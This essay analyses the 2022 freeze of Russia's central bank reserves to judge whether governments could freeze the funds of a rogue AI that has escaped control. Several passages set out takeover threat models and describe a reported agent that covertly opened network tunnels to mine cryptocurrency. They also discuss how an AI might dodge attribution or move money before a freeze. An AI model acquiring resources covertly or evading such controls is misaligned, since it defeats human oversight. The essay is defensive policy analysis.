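# Freezing a Rogue AI's Assets: What the 2022 Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves Shows

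## What an asset freeze is and why it matters for a rogue AI

An asset freeze is a legal order that forbids anyone bound by it from moving, paying out or dealing in a target's property. The target still owns the property. Governments freeze the assets of people, companies and other states, usually as part of sanctions imposed for reasons of foreign policy or national security. In February 2022, within days of the invasion of Ukraine, a coalition of governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. The case bears on whether governments could also stop an AI system that had escaped human control from spending a large sum of money it had gained through computer networks.

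Most wealth is an entry in someone else's records. A bank deposit is a line in the bank's books showing what the bank owes a customer. When the customer pays a bill, the bank reduces that amount and tells another bank to increase an amount in its own books. The payment doesn't happen until the customer's bank acts. Stocks and bonds work in much the same way. Many of them no longer exist on paper. Issuers create them through an accounting entry, most often in the books of a central securities depository, an institution that registers securities and settles trades in them (Banque de France, 2023). According to the Bundesbank's *Central securities depositories in Europe* (2025), a depository generally keeps the securities in its care as one collective holding, in which each account holder has a documented share. A sale changes the recorded shares without moving anything physical.

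A government that wants to stop such wealth from moving can therefore leave it where it is and instruct the record-keeper not to change the entry. The record-keeper is usually called a custodian, meaning a bank, depository, exchange or other body that holds an asset for someone else and can refuse to move it. Euroclear, a Belgian depository, held a large part of Russia's reserves, according to Brookings' *What is the status of Russia’s frozen sovereign assets?* (2025).

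Several custodians may stand between an owner and a security. An investor's bank can use a larger bank abroad, which has an account at the depository. Any of them can refuse a transfer, but some may not know who the investor is. The Bundesbank notes that the account holders at a depository are usually custodian banks, which deposit their customers' securities there along with their own. The investor's name may appear only in the books of a bank further down the chain.

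### Freezing, confiscating and reversing

The British rules give a fair idea of what a freeze involves. *UK financial sanctions general guidance*, published by OFSI, the UK Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, sets out the main prohibitions: nobody bound by the order may deal with the target's property, make money or other resources available to the target, or help to get around either ban. "Dealing" covers almost anything that would change the amount, location or ownership of the funds, including the routine management of an investment portfolio. Whoever has the property must freeze it immediately and report it once they know, or have reasonable cause to suspect, that it belongs to a target. The test is what an honest and reasonable person would have concluded from the facts, so a bank cannot escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs.

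Under the Council of the European Union's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024), a bank may keep adding interest to a frozen account, along with payments due under contracts made before the freeze, but the owner cannot spend any of the money without permission. Owners may also keep living in their own houses, though they need permission to rent them out. The freeze is meant to stop them from using property to get money, goods or services, but it allows personal use. This distinction would be hard to apply to an AI, because the closest thing it has to a house is the computers it runs on, and a government may want to deny it those.

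Confiscation goes further than a freeze because it takes away ownership of the property. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, calls frozen property "blocked" and stresses that the target still owns it but loses the use of it. In Britain, frozen money stays with whoever holds it, and OFSI, the UK Treasury's sanctions office, does not take it for safekeeping. The Council of the European Union says that freezes are not punishments and that confiscation falls under each member state's national law, not EU sanctions as such.

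Governments can agree on a freeze much more easily than on a confiscation. Brookings reported in 2025 that, three years after freezing Russia's reserves, the governments concerned had still not agreed to seize the money outright, mostly because of legal barriers and the fear of weakening international norms. Against a rogue AI, a freeze might be enough for a while, since the urgent aim would be to stop the spending. Governments could decide later who should get the money.

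Freezing an account is different from reversing a payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that banks can often undo a transfer, for instance when the sender has made a mistake about the recipient. A freeze affects only what is still in the account. If an AI paid for a month of computing power on Monday and the freeze order came on Tuesday, the AI could still use the computing power it had bought.

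A freeze can even make it harder to give money back. For example, OFAC says that a shipping company that finds a blocked person has an interest in a package must keep it rather than return it to the sender. In the EU, someone who pays into a frozen account by mistake has to apply for permission to recover the payment. So if an AI had stolen its money, a freeze would keep the money from being moved, but the victims would still need a court or an official to return it to them. Securing the money still has some value, and OFSI's list of purposes for financial sanctions includes protecting assets misappropriated from a country until they can be repatriated.

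### Naming the target

A custodian has to know whose property to freeze. Governments tell it by designation, which means officially naming a person or body as a target of sanctions. The UK can designate a target on reasonable suspicion, which requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. In March 2026, for example, it designated the company Tian Xu International Technology PLC. According to the UK government's *Sanctions Notice Global Human Rights 26 March 2026* (2026), ministers had reasonable grounds to suspect that the company was associated with Prince Group, which they linked to human rights abuses.

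The UK government's *Starter guide to UK sanctions* explains that the "designated persons" on such lists can be individuals or entities, and its definition of entities covers businesses, public bodies and other organisations but does not mention software.

Many targets keep property in other people's names. The beneficial owner is the person who actually owns or controls property registered in another name. For example, a designated businessman who trades through a friend's bank account is the beneficial owner of the money in it. Sanctions law is meant to cover property that a target controls as well as property in the target's own name. In one of OFSI's examples, a designated person uses a relative or friend to enter into transactions, and the restrictions then apply to the relative or friend too, even though they are not on any sanctions list. The rule is broad, but it helps only when somebody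 has evidence of the connection.

### Central bank reserves

The assets that governments froze in 2022 belonged to Russia's central bank. A central bank issues a country's currency and tries to keep its value steady. Its reserves are the foreign assets it holds for that work, mainly foreign bonds, deposits in foreign currency, and gold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires reserves to be "readily available to and controlled by monetary authorities", which means the central bank must be able to use them when it needs them.

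A central bank uses its reserves mainly to support its own currency. When people rush to sell that currency, its price falls and imports become more expensive. The central bank can counter this by using some of its dollars or euros to buy its own currency. For this it wants deposits, which it can withdraw quickly and whose value hardly changes from day to day. It can put reserves beyond what it expects to need into bonds, which pay more but are less predictable. Chenard, Eichengreen and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Not All Foreign Exchange Reserves Are Created Alike*, and mention that central banks often report their foreign currency deposits as "balances abroad".

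A state could keep its reserves at home, but *Banks are stopping Putin from tapping a $630 billion war chest* (Gordon, 2022) explains that governments often prefer to hold them overseas to avoid costly cross-border transactions and have direct access to foreign currency and debt markets. Other central banks provide services for this. The New York Fed's *International Services & Seminars* describes accounts in which foreign central banks can hold, invest and make payments in dollars, along with custody services for securities and gold.

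This arrangement is convenient in ordinary times, but it lets a foreign record-keeper refuse transactions. Gold in a vault at home is the exception because no foreign custodian can block access to it, though the central bank still has to find a buyer before it can use the gold to support the currency.

### Why a rogue AI would want money

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Marino and Juels use the term in nearly the same way, for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. An AI that a thief uses to empty bank accounts is not rogue in this sense, however capable it is. The thief can be named, and ordinary sanctions and criminal law apply.

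Money plays a supporting role in arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people against their will. The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with a quite harmless final aim might still seek money, much as people with very different plans all find money useful. With money, an AI could rent computing power, buy goods and services, and hire people to do what software cannot. Computing power matters most in the argument because an AI would need machines to run more copies of itself. Marino and Juels even argue that mere access to cryptocurrency, digital money that people can hold without a bank, should count as a dangerous capability in an AI, because it is so close to the ability to acquire resources in general.

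There is a little evidence that AI systems can start gathering resources without being told to. Marino and Juels cite a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. This is still far from holding on to a fortune and spending it.

Money is useful to an AI only while other people accept it and nobody blocks it. A cloud company has to take the payment and supply the machines. A hired helper has to believe the wages will arrive. If the money is in a bank, the bank has to carry out the transfer. A freeze is attractive as a defence because it could cut the AI off from its suppliers even if nobody knew where the AI was running or how to shut it down.

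A freeze would not affect computing power that the AI has stolen, or people it has persuaded to help for free. The purposes of sanctions, according to OFSI, include coercion, which means penalizing bad conduct so heavily that the target gives it up, and denying the target key resources. We don't know whether a rogue AI would behave better in the hope of getting its money back, so the case for a freeze has to rest on denying the AI resources.

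### What a freeze needs in order to work

A freeze succeeds only if the authorities know which assets the AI controls (attribution), have power over whoever holds them (reach), and act before the AI moves them (timing).

Attribution means establishing who owns or controls an asset with enough confidence to act. Even with human targets, this takes some care. OFSI gives the example of a bank customer who shares a name with a listed Syrian general but is a British-born teenager. The Council of the European Union warns that a list of names alone is hard to apply and can lead banks to freeze the wrong person's money, so it asks for dates of birth, passport numbers and, for companies, registration numbers.

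A freeze reaches an asset when its holder obeys the order. UK sanctions bind everyone in the UK, as well as British people and companies anywhere in the world. US sanctions also bind US citizens abroad and the foreign branches of US companies. Holders who break a freeze can be prosecuted or fined, while EU rules protect a bank that freezes the wrong account in good faith, unless it was negligent. A foreign bank with no ties to these jurisdictions is under much less pressure to comply.

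A freeze also fails to reach assets when authorities have no custodian to instruct. The Council of the European Union expects authorities to stop a target from moving a suitcase of banknotes, but officers have to find the suitcase first. Cryptocurrency can pose the same problem when its owner keeps the secret keys.

A freeze must be timed so that the order arrives while the asset is still there. A target who expects to be listed has good reason to empty the account first, so governments try to give no warning. The UK keeps the names of targets out of its sanctions regulations and puts them on a separate list, which it can publish as soon as ministers decide. OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for high value dealers art market participants* explains that immediate publication limits the opportunity for "asset flight".

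Russia met the condition of attribution almost perfectly, because its central bank was a named public institution and its foreign custodians knew whose reserves they held. An AI might not meet this condition at all, since it has no passport or date of birth and could use accounts that other people had opened. A bank that checked its customers against a sanctions list would have nothing to match.

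## How Russia's central bank reserves were frozen in February 2022

Nobody doubted who owned Russia's reserves, but the governments that froze them still had to bring enough custodians under legal orders before Russia moved the money. They had been planning for a Russian attack since November 2021. They announced the freeze on Saturday 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, and the first orders took effect on Monday 28 February.

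### Preparation from November 2021

Planning began when Western intelligence services found strong evidence that Russian forces were gathering along the Ukrainian border. According to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022), President Biden asked Janet Yellen, the US Treasury secretary, to draw up measures to use if Russia invaded, and American officials began working through them with the EU, Britain and others. A State Department official told the newspaper that senior administration officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states. If the calls continued at that rate from mid-November until the invasion, they totalled 140 to 210 hours.

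Accounts differ on how much of that time was spent on the central bank. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022), held on the Monday morning of the US order, officials said they had been discussing this measure for months, including the legal mechanism and the coordination it would need. They said they had also been talking to American financial regulators since the end of 2021 about possible side effects. According to the Financial Times, however, pre-war planning concentrated on which Russian banks to cut off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, and the central bank became a priority only after the invasion.

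Both accounts could be true if the Americans had worked out an option that few people in other capitals knew about. The Japan Times reports that the staff of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, shared the plan with only a few people because they feared Russian intelligence would discover it.

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February. Within hours Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent the US Treasury and the State Department a written proposal for acting against Russia's central bank, and her prime minister raised it with the other G7 leaders the same day. That night Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister and a former head of the European Central Bank, argued for it at an emergency EU summit because he thought Russia could use its reserves to soften the effect of every other sanction. The BBC's *Why the world is waging economic war on Russia* notes that the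 central bank had already used reserves that day to help rescue the rouble from a record low.

### From the announcement to the orders

On Saturday morning Sullivan's staff gathered in his West Wing office and waited for Biden to join them on a secure line. In Brussels, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spent the day phoning the other governments to try to get them to agree. The talks stalled while Yellen went through the details of the central bank measure. The Europeans worried that Russia would hear of the measure, so von der Leyen asked Draghi to settle it with Yellen directly, and by the evening they had a deal.

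The announcement came at 5 p.m. in Washington, which was 11 p.m. in Brussels and 1 a.m. on Sunday in Moscow. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022) was issued by the leaders of the Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States. Japan joined them on Sunday, according to US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022).

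At this point the leaders had promised a freeze, but their lawyers had not settled how to carry it out. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), held that Saturday, a reporter asked whether the United States was freezing the central bank's assets or doing something less. The official replied that the government was "still finalizing the specific execution modality", and that the measure could cover the bank's new transactions as well as the assets it already had. The official also said it would apply to all $630 billion of Russia's reserves, about twice what it eventually reached.

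The US order followed on Monday 28 February. Officials began briefing reporters at 7:04 a.m. Washington time, about 38 hours after 5 p.m. on Saturday, and said the order would take effect as soon as it was issued. They had timed it to be in place before American markets opened.

Canada and the EU acted on the same day. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022) announced that Canadian financial institutions could no longer deal with Russia's central bank, "effective immediately". The EU imposed its ban through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022), which entered into force on the day it was published, 28 February, with no hour specified. Ahari (2025), in *The role of Central Banks in the European Union regarding EU Sanctions*, explains that such a regulation binds everyone in the EU, including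 the central banks, without further national law. But it rests on a foreign policy decision that all the member states must approve, so 27 governments had to agree within two days.

Britain took longer, although the Financial Times describes a frantic weekend in which Treasury officials tried to finish the details before London's markets opened at 7 a.m. on Monday. The UK government's *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions Targeted at the Central Bank*, published that day, announced an intention to ban transactions. The ban is in the UK government's *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022* (2022), which ministers made at 11:30 a.m. on Tuesday 1 March. It came into force at 5 p.m., at the end of the second day of trading and 67 hours after the announcement in Washington.

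Japan's measures also date from 1 March. According to White & Case's *Japan Imposes Additional Sanctions Against Russia* (2022), Japan gave the Russian commercial banks it named that day until 31 March before the restrictions applied, but it gave the central bank no such delay.

The Swiss date is harder to establish. According to Switzerland's State Secretariat for International Finance, the country banned loans to the central bank and trading in its securities on 28 February, and was to restrict the bank's access to its reserves afterwards. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that people could get permission to wind up contracts made before 6 p.m. on Friday 4 March, which suggests that the ban on managing the reserves began then, almost six days after the announcement. However, The Local quotes a Swiss ministry as saying that the ban began a month after the invasion. The ministry may have meant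 a later version, since Switzerland went on to widen the ban to cover another Russian state fund.

Sanctions on banks often start after a delay to give other firms time to end their business with the target. For example, two directives that the US Treasury issued on 24 February, one on foreign banks' accounts in America and one on new debt and shares, did not take effect until 26 March (Federal Register, 2022). A month's notice to the central bank would have made the order freezing its reserves almost useless.

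### Whether announcing first was a risk

Russia had 38 hours' warning between the announcement and the US order, and it seems to have used that time to try to move its reserves. Officials said on the Monday call that the central bank had been trying since the announcement to bring its assets home or move them to safe havens. Over the weekend, allies had told them to expect "a great deal of asset flight" from institutions around the world on Monday morning. An EU official told the Financial Times that Moscow had reportedly started placing orders, so the measures had to be ready by the time the markets opened, or banks would process the trades.

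The officials who made these statements wanted the freeze to look necessary and successful. They did not describe any particular order or say how much Russia had tried to move. Still, it would be surprising if the central bank had done nothing after hearing that it was about to lose access to its money.

The weekend probably did more than anything else to limit the damage. The central bank could send instructions on Saturday night, but hardly anyone was working to carry them out. The bond markets were closed, so it would have struggled to sell its bonds. The main systems that banks use to pay each other in dollars and euros were closed too, so it could not readily move large deposits from one bank to another. Its instructions would have had to wait for the working week, which gave the governments a chance to reach the banks first.

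This protection ended before the US order came. The Tokyo market opened at 9 a.m. on Monday, which was 7 p.m. on Sunday in Washington and 26 hours after the announcement. London opened seven hours later, five hours before the American press call. British custodians could therefore have dealt with the central bank on Monday morning without breaking a British ban, although any that were branches of American banks were subject to the US order from midday.

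During those hours the governments depended on custodians to refuse business that was still legal. At least one important institution seems to have been willing to do so. *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves* reports that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, confirmed to Exante Data over the weekend that any Russian deposits it held were now frozen, although the EU had not yet adopted its regulation. Commercial banks had reasons to be just as careful, since they could expect a formal order within hours and would have had to justify rushing through a large payment for Russia that morning.

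The delay in completing bond trades also helped. Buyers and sellers usually exchange the bond for the money a day or two after agreeing on a price, so a bond that Russia managed to sell on Monday morning would probably still have been in its account when the order reached the depository.

If the governments had kept quiet until Monday, Russia would have had no official warning, but the plan would have been hard to keep secret. All 27 EU members had to approve the measure, several other governments were writing their own versions, and the Europeans were already worried about leaks on Saturday afternoon. If Russia had found out privately, it could have placed its orders with banks that knew nothing about the plan and had no reason to refuse. The public announcement alerted Russia and the custodians at the same time.

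Surprise mattered at least as much as the speed of action after the announcement. Russia had months to move its reserves while its troops were gathering, but it left a large part of them in the countries most likely to impose sanctions. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Costs* (2022), a US official quoted Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, as admitting that "no one could have predicted" the action against the central bank. An AI that expected a freeze might not make the same mistake, and if its money could move at weekends, it would have the full 38 hours to act on an announcement like this one.

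### Banning transactions instead of listing the owner

The United States and the EU banned transactions with Russia's central bank instead of designating it for an ordinary asset freeze, but the result was nearly the same.

OFAC's *Directive 4 (as amended) under Executive Order 14024* prohibits any "United States person" from taking part in "any transaction involving the Central Bank of the Russian Federation", including transferring assets to the central bank and exchanging currency on its behalf. The ban also covers the Russian finance ministry and the National Wealth Fund, a state savings fund. Officials included both so that the central bank could not turn to them for a bailout. OFAC made minor changes to the wording in 2023, but the original version of 28 February 2022 prohibited the same activities, and OFAC (2026) still describes the ban in these terms.

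OFAC put the central bank on a list for targets that face narrower restrictions, according to White & Case's *US Expands Sanctions to Include Russia's Central Bank and Direct Investment Fund*. It did not put the bank on the SDN list, its main list of people and companies whose property Americans must block. In principle, dealings that the directive does not mention remain legal. But an American bank cannot pay out a deposit or sell a security without making a transaction, so the assets are "stuck in that institution", as one official put it on the Monday call.

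The EU had two regulations to choose from, both dating from Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Regulation 269/2014 imposes an ordinary asset freeze on listed people and organisations. Regulation 833/2014 restricts certain kinds of business with Russia, such as trading in the securities of its state banks. The Council used the second regulation, adding Article 5a(4), which prohibits any transaction that has to do with managing the central bank's reserves or assets. It did not add the bank to the asset-freeze list in Regulation 269/2014.

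According to Ahari, the ban works like a freeze in practice because the central bank cannot move money in the EU without somebody there to take the other side of the transaction, and nobody there may do so. The European Commission's wording keeps the legal distinction between the ban and a freeze. In its questions and answers, *Central Bank of Russia* (2023), the Commission answers whether the assets are frozen by repeating the terms of the ban, and elsewhere it calls them "immobilised".

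The narrower wording has some practical advantages. European companies that still operate in Russia have to pay taxes there, and the Commission lets them pay the central bank directly because paying a tax does not help the bank manage its reserves. If the EU had listed the central bank under Regulation 269/2014, the ban on making money available to it would probably have covered these payments unless the Council wrote an exception. The narrower rule also lets a member state authorise a transaction that is strictly necessary for financial stability, after telling the Commission and the other member states.

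The other governments reached the same result in slightly different ways. The UK government banned financial services for managing the central bank's reserves, defining those reserves to include cheques, derivatives and gold bars. Japan came closest to an ordinary freeze. The law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu lists the central bank among the parties that Japan has designated for asset freezing.

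The EU rule also applies to anyone acting on the central bank's behalf or at its direction. The Commission tells firms to judge each case separately by looking at who owns the company, whether the transaction fits its stated business and whether it has acted for the central bank before. So even in this case, custodians could have trouble telling whom an unfamiliar company was acting for when it gave them an order.

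The governments also avoided going to court, which would have been slow and might have failed. Under the rule of state immunity, international law generally protects a central bank's property from foreign courts. Ahari follows the legal scholars who think this rule does not cover measures that a government or legislature takes without a court. He acknowledges that some scholars disagree, and that it seems odd for the legality of a freeze to depend on which branch of government ordered it.

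### What happened to a single bond

To see how the ban worked, suppose Russia's central bank owned a euro bond worth €100 million, which paid 1% interest every February and was due for repayment in February 2025. It kept the bond at Euroclear Bank, the part of the Euroclear group that holds securities for clients around the world.

Janis Rosewick, an analyst at Euroclear Bank's supervisor, the National Bank of Belgium, writes in Financial Forum that Euroclear holds securities worth €18.3 trillion for more than 1,800 clients in over 110 countries. The Central Bank of Russia had been a client since long before the invasion, so Euroclear did not have to trace the owner through a chain of other banks.

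Before the freeze, the central bank could have turned the bond into roubles. It would have found a buyer and told Euroclear to move the bond to the buyer's account. Euroclear would have credited the price to the central bank's cash account. The central bank could then have sent the cash to a commercial bank and used it to buy roubles.

After 28 February the central bank could still send those instructions, since EU law had no force over its staff in Moscow, but Euroclear could no longer legally transfer the bond or pay out any cash. Buyers in the EU could not take part in the sale either. A buyer in a country without sanctions might have agreed to a price, but the deal would have been worth little because only Euroclear could move the bond to the buyer's account.

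The issuer, the government or company that had borrowed the money, had to change the least. It could no longer do business with the central bank directly, for example by agreeing to buy a bond back early. But it still owed interest to whoever held the bond, and it normally paid this through the depository without dealing with each investor. Passing interest and repayments on to investors is one of a depository's regular jobs (Havrylchyk, 2025). After the freeze, the issuer's money continued to arrive at Euroclear, which could no longer pass on the central bank's share.

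In this example, Euroclear would have received €1 million in interest in February 2023 and the same amount in 2024. In February 2025 it would have received the last €1 million of interest and the €100 million repayment, bringing the total to €103 million in cash. Normally the central bank would have withdrawn that money or bought another bond, but both would count as managing its reserves, so the cash had to stay at Euroclear.

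Rosewick reports that Russian assets had added about €160 billion to Euroclear Bank's balance sheet by the end of March 2024. Two years later, €200 billion of its €237 billion balance sheet was connected with sanctioned Russian assets, according to Euroclear figures published by the Russian state news agency TASS (2026). These figures include the property of other sanctioned Russians as well as the central bank's.

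The change from bonds to cash also changed who owned the assets. A bond held at Euroclear belongs to the client, but cash becomes Euroclear's property, and Euroclear owes the client the same amount. The sanctions suspend this debt without cancelling it. In the meantime, Euroclear has to invest the cash safely and pays the central bank no interest. It earned €4.4 billion in 2023 on cash from sanctioned Russian assets. Because this income belonged to Euroclear, the EU could later direct most of the net profit from the central bank's share to Ukraine without confiscating anything from Russia.

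Obeying the order has also exposed Euroclear to Russian retaliation through its link with Russia's own depository. Rosewick puts Euroclear's direct costs from the sanctions and the Russian response at €62 million in 2023. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the central bank in a claim against the company. In its *Update on Russian sanctioned assets* (2026), Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction and confirms that the assets remain immobilised. Euroclear could disregard the ruling because EU law does not recognise it, whereas a depository based in Moscow would have had to obey.

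### Why moving dollars abroad did not protect them

Russia had partly prepared for sanctions. US officials said on the Monday call that after invading Crimea in 2014, Russia had moved much of its assets out of the United States but kept them in dollars. Exante Data points to a particularly big change in 2018, when Russia sold US government bonds and its deposits rose sharply. Exante's analysts suspected that much of the money had gone to banks or central banks in Europe, though they could not show exactly where.

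The United States keeps some control over dollars held at foreign banks. Suppose Russia's central bank had $100 million at a bank in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt bank would owe Russia that sum and, to pay it in dollars, would normally have its own account at a bank in New York. If Russia wanted to send the money to a supplier's bank in Asia, the New York bank would be asked to take it from the Frankfurt bank's account and credit the bank in Asia. The New York bank is a United States person, so Directive 4 would require it to refuse.

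On the call, the officials went further and said that the order prohibited anyone in the world from making dollar transactions with the central bank. The directive itself applies only to United States persons and to attempts to get around the ban. In theory, a foreign bank could still move dollars between two of its customers by changing its own books. But it would have trouble paying anyone who banked elsewhere, because large dollar payments between banks usually pass through an American bank.

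The second obstacle was that several countries had joined the freeze. The Frankfurt bank was in the EU, so from 28 February it had to refuse the central bank's instructions whatever currency the account was in. Banks in Japan had to do the same from 1 March. Changing the dollars into euros, yen or pounds would not have helped for long either, because the governments that issued those currencies were taking part. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy US Treasury secretary, told the Financial Times that officials knew Russia "really couldn't find another convertible currency".

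To keep the money available, Russia would have needed to hold it outside the coalition and be able to spend it without using the coalition's banks. Some of its reserves met both conditions. On the day of the US order, Exante Data noted that Russia could still access its Chinese renminbi and the gold it kept at home.

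## How much of Russia's money the freeze reached and what it achieved

The freeze caught about half of Russia's reserves. In March 2022 Russian finance minister Anton Siluanov said that sanctions had cut Russia off from $300 billion of its roughly $640 billion in reserves, according to Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia*. Reuters' *What and where are Russia’s $300 billion in reserves frozen* gives the same frozen sum but a total of $612 billion, based on different central bank figures. The frozen sum is 47% of the larger total and 49% of the smaller one.

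### What the freeze caught and what it missed

The table shows what the reserves consisted of at the start of 2022. Reuters lists the amounts in foreign currencies other than the renminbi. The amounts for gold and renminbi follow from the percentages in Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*.

| Holding | Value ($ billion) | Share of reserves |
|---|---|---|
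| Euros | 207 | 34% |
| US dollars | 67 | 11% |
| Pounds | 37 | 6% |
| Yen | 36 | 6% |
| Canadian dollars | 19 | 3% |
| Australian and Singapore dollars, Swiss francs | 9 | 1% |
| Gold | 132 | 22% |
| Renminbi | 105 | 17% |

Without the gold and renminbi, the holdings come to $375 billion, $75 billion more than Russia says was frozen. The most likely reason is that assets in the coalition's currencies can be held outside its countries. If Russia had a euro deposit at a bank outside the coalition, for example, EU law did not require that bank to freeze it. But the central bank has never published a detailed list of what the coalition froze, so this is a guess.

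An older breakdown by country comes closer to $300 billion. The central bank's report on reserve management (Bank of Russia, 2022) gives the shares for mid-2021, when these assets were worth $585 billion. France accounted for 12.2%, Japan for 10.0%, Germany for 9.5%, the United States for 6.6% and Britain for 4.5%, while Austria and Canada together made up another 5.8%. All seven countries took part in the freeze, and their combined share was worth about $284 billion.

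However, the breakdown does not show who held the assets. The central bank sorted its bonds by the country of the issuer and its deposits by the country of the bank. A French government bond in Russia's account at Euroclear, a Belgian depository, therefore counted as French. Belgium does not appear in the breakdown, although Euroclear turned out to hold most of the frozen money.

European custodians held most of the frozen reserves. Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida (2025), in *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, a briefing for the European Parliament, put the EU's share at about €210 billion, out of nearly €300 billion worldwide. According to Brookings, the Belgian depository Euroclear manages about 90% of the frozen reserves in the EU, and the United States holds only about $5 billion. An American order to American custodians would therefore have directly frozen less than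 2% of the money, though it would also have obstructed dollar payments elsewhere. The freeze depended on Belgium more than on any other country, which later gave the Belgian government a strong say over what happened to the money.

The freeze did not reach Russia's gold because the central bank kept all of it in vaults inside the country. According to Interfax, the bank acknowledged that it could not protect its dollars and euros the same way. Russia's renminbi investments were in China, which did not join the freeze.

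Russia also had special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to its members. It received $17.5 billion worth in August 2021, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s reserves ended 2021 at an all-time high of $630.5bn* (2022). These were not frozen, but Russia would have struggled to turn them into dollars or euros. To pay a supplier, a member must first find another member willing to exchange the drawing rights for ordinary currency, and four of the five currencies that determine their value belong to members of the coalition.

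### Why the totals range from $280 billion to over $330 billion

Brookings reports that a task force of the G7, the EU and Australia estimated the frozen reserves at $280 billion, while many experts and Russia's central bank put them between $300 billion and $330 billion. The European Parliament's briefing gives a higher figure of nearly €300 billion, or about $350 billion at late-2025 exchange rates.

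The estimates differ partly because they include different countries. Caprile and colleagues give €260 billion for the EU and the other G7 countries, and their larger figure adds countries outside the G7. *Immobilised Russian assets*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also gives about €260 billion.

Exchange rates account for much of the rest. Most of the frozen money is in euros, but people usually quote the total in dollars. At the May 2022 exchange rate, €210 billion was worth about $224 billion. By March 2026 it was worth $244 billion, an increase of $20 billion although nobody had frozen anything more. Interest payments on the bonds also add to the total, and changes in bond prices can move it either way.

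Better records would settle some of these questions, but Russia has made its own harder to obtain. A month after the freeze, the Bank of Russia announced in *Disclosure of Russia's international reserves* (2022) that, to reduce the risk from sanctions, it was suspending its regular reports on how it managed its reserves. The bank continued to publish the total value of its reserves.

### The search for the missing money

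For more than a year, EU officials could not say where most of the money was. In May 2022 Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, announced that member states had frozen about €23 billion of the central bank's assets. LB.ua (2022) reports that this was the first figure the EU had released and that it was much lower than people had expected. Reynders compared it with $100 billion frozen by the United States. The US figure looks far too high, because the central bank held only $67 billion in dollars worldwide.

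By February 2023, EU authorities had still identified only €33.8 billion of an expected €250 billion, according to bne IntelliNews (2023). They admitted that the expected figure came from Russia's own accounts, not from the institutions that were supposed to hold the money. The rest, according to the article, "presumably" remained under Russian control. Forty-five members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders to ask for a central register of the assets.

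The conclusion was wrong, and public evidence already contradicted it. By the end of September 2022, Euroclear Bank's balance sheet had grown by €88.7 billion in a year, to €119.9 billion, and Euroclear (2022) attributed the increase to blocked payments. Some of the cash belonged to other sanctioned Russians, but the increase was more than twice the amount the authorities said they had found, and it did not include bonds that had yet to mature.

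The authorities had not required the holders to report. Under the EU's ordinary asset freeze, custodians must tell the authorities what they have frozen, but the ban on transactions with the central bank had no reporting duty of its own until the EU added one on 25 February 2023. The European Commission explains that anyone holding the central bank's assets had to report their value on 27 April to the national authority and the Commission, and update the figures every three months. Companies that held nothing did not have to reply.

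The first reports were due by 12 May. On 25 May Christian Wigand, a Commission spokesman, said member states had reported more than €200 billion, according to Interfax's *Russian Central Bank assets frozen in EU more than 200 bln euros*. The known total had increased sixfold in about three months. Russia could not have moved €170 billion into the EU in that time, and would have had no reason to, so the money must already have been there.

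This was possible because a ban on transactions binds everyone who holds the assets, so the Council did not need a list of accounts in February 2022. Euroclear knew its client and stopped the transactions whether or not anyone in Brussels knew the amount. This was easy because the central bank held its assets in its own name. Reuters notes that it did not use chains of nominal owners.

A freeze works only if whoever holds the assets can recognise their owner. By May 2023 the EU had frozen €24.1 billion of private Russian assets but was still having trouble finding the property of sanctioned billionaires, according to BNN Bloomberg. A ban on dealing with a rogue AI would also bind every bank at once, but a bank that mistook the AI for an ordinary customer would keep making its payments.

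### The effect on Russia

Russia's central bank held a record $643.2 billion in reserves on 18 February 2022, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Has Found No Place Yet to Invest Reserves After Sanctions* (2022). Ten days later, the freeze stopped it from selling most of its dollars and euros to buy roubles, its usual way of defending the currency. It had to find other ways to get people to keep roubles or to stop them from selling.

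Russia's central bank first raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20% on 28 February, to make rouble savings more attractive. It also limited how much foreign currency people could send abroad or withdraw in cash, stopped foreigners from unfriendly countries selling Russian securities, and suspended share trading in Moscow.

Russia required exporters to sell 80% of their foreign currency earnings for roubles. This supported the currency without using reserves, so it partly made up for the ones Russia had lost.

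In its summary of the year's work, Bank of Russia (2022) describes the capital controls as a response to the freezing of Russian assets, including some of its own reserves, and says that the loss of dollars and euros limited its ability to steady the currency market. It also reports that demand for cash during the panic exceeded its peak at the start of the Covid pandemic, and that banks borrowed ten trillion roubles from the central bank. Households began returning their money to the banks in mid-March.

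The rouble fell sharply and then recovered. A dollar cost about 80 roubles just before the invasion, about 120 at the official rate on 11 March, and around 80 again by early April. By the end of June it cost a little over 50, so the rouble was stronger than before the war. By then the central bank had cut its interest rate back to 9.5%.

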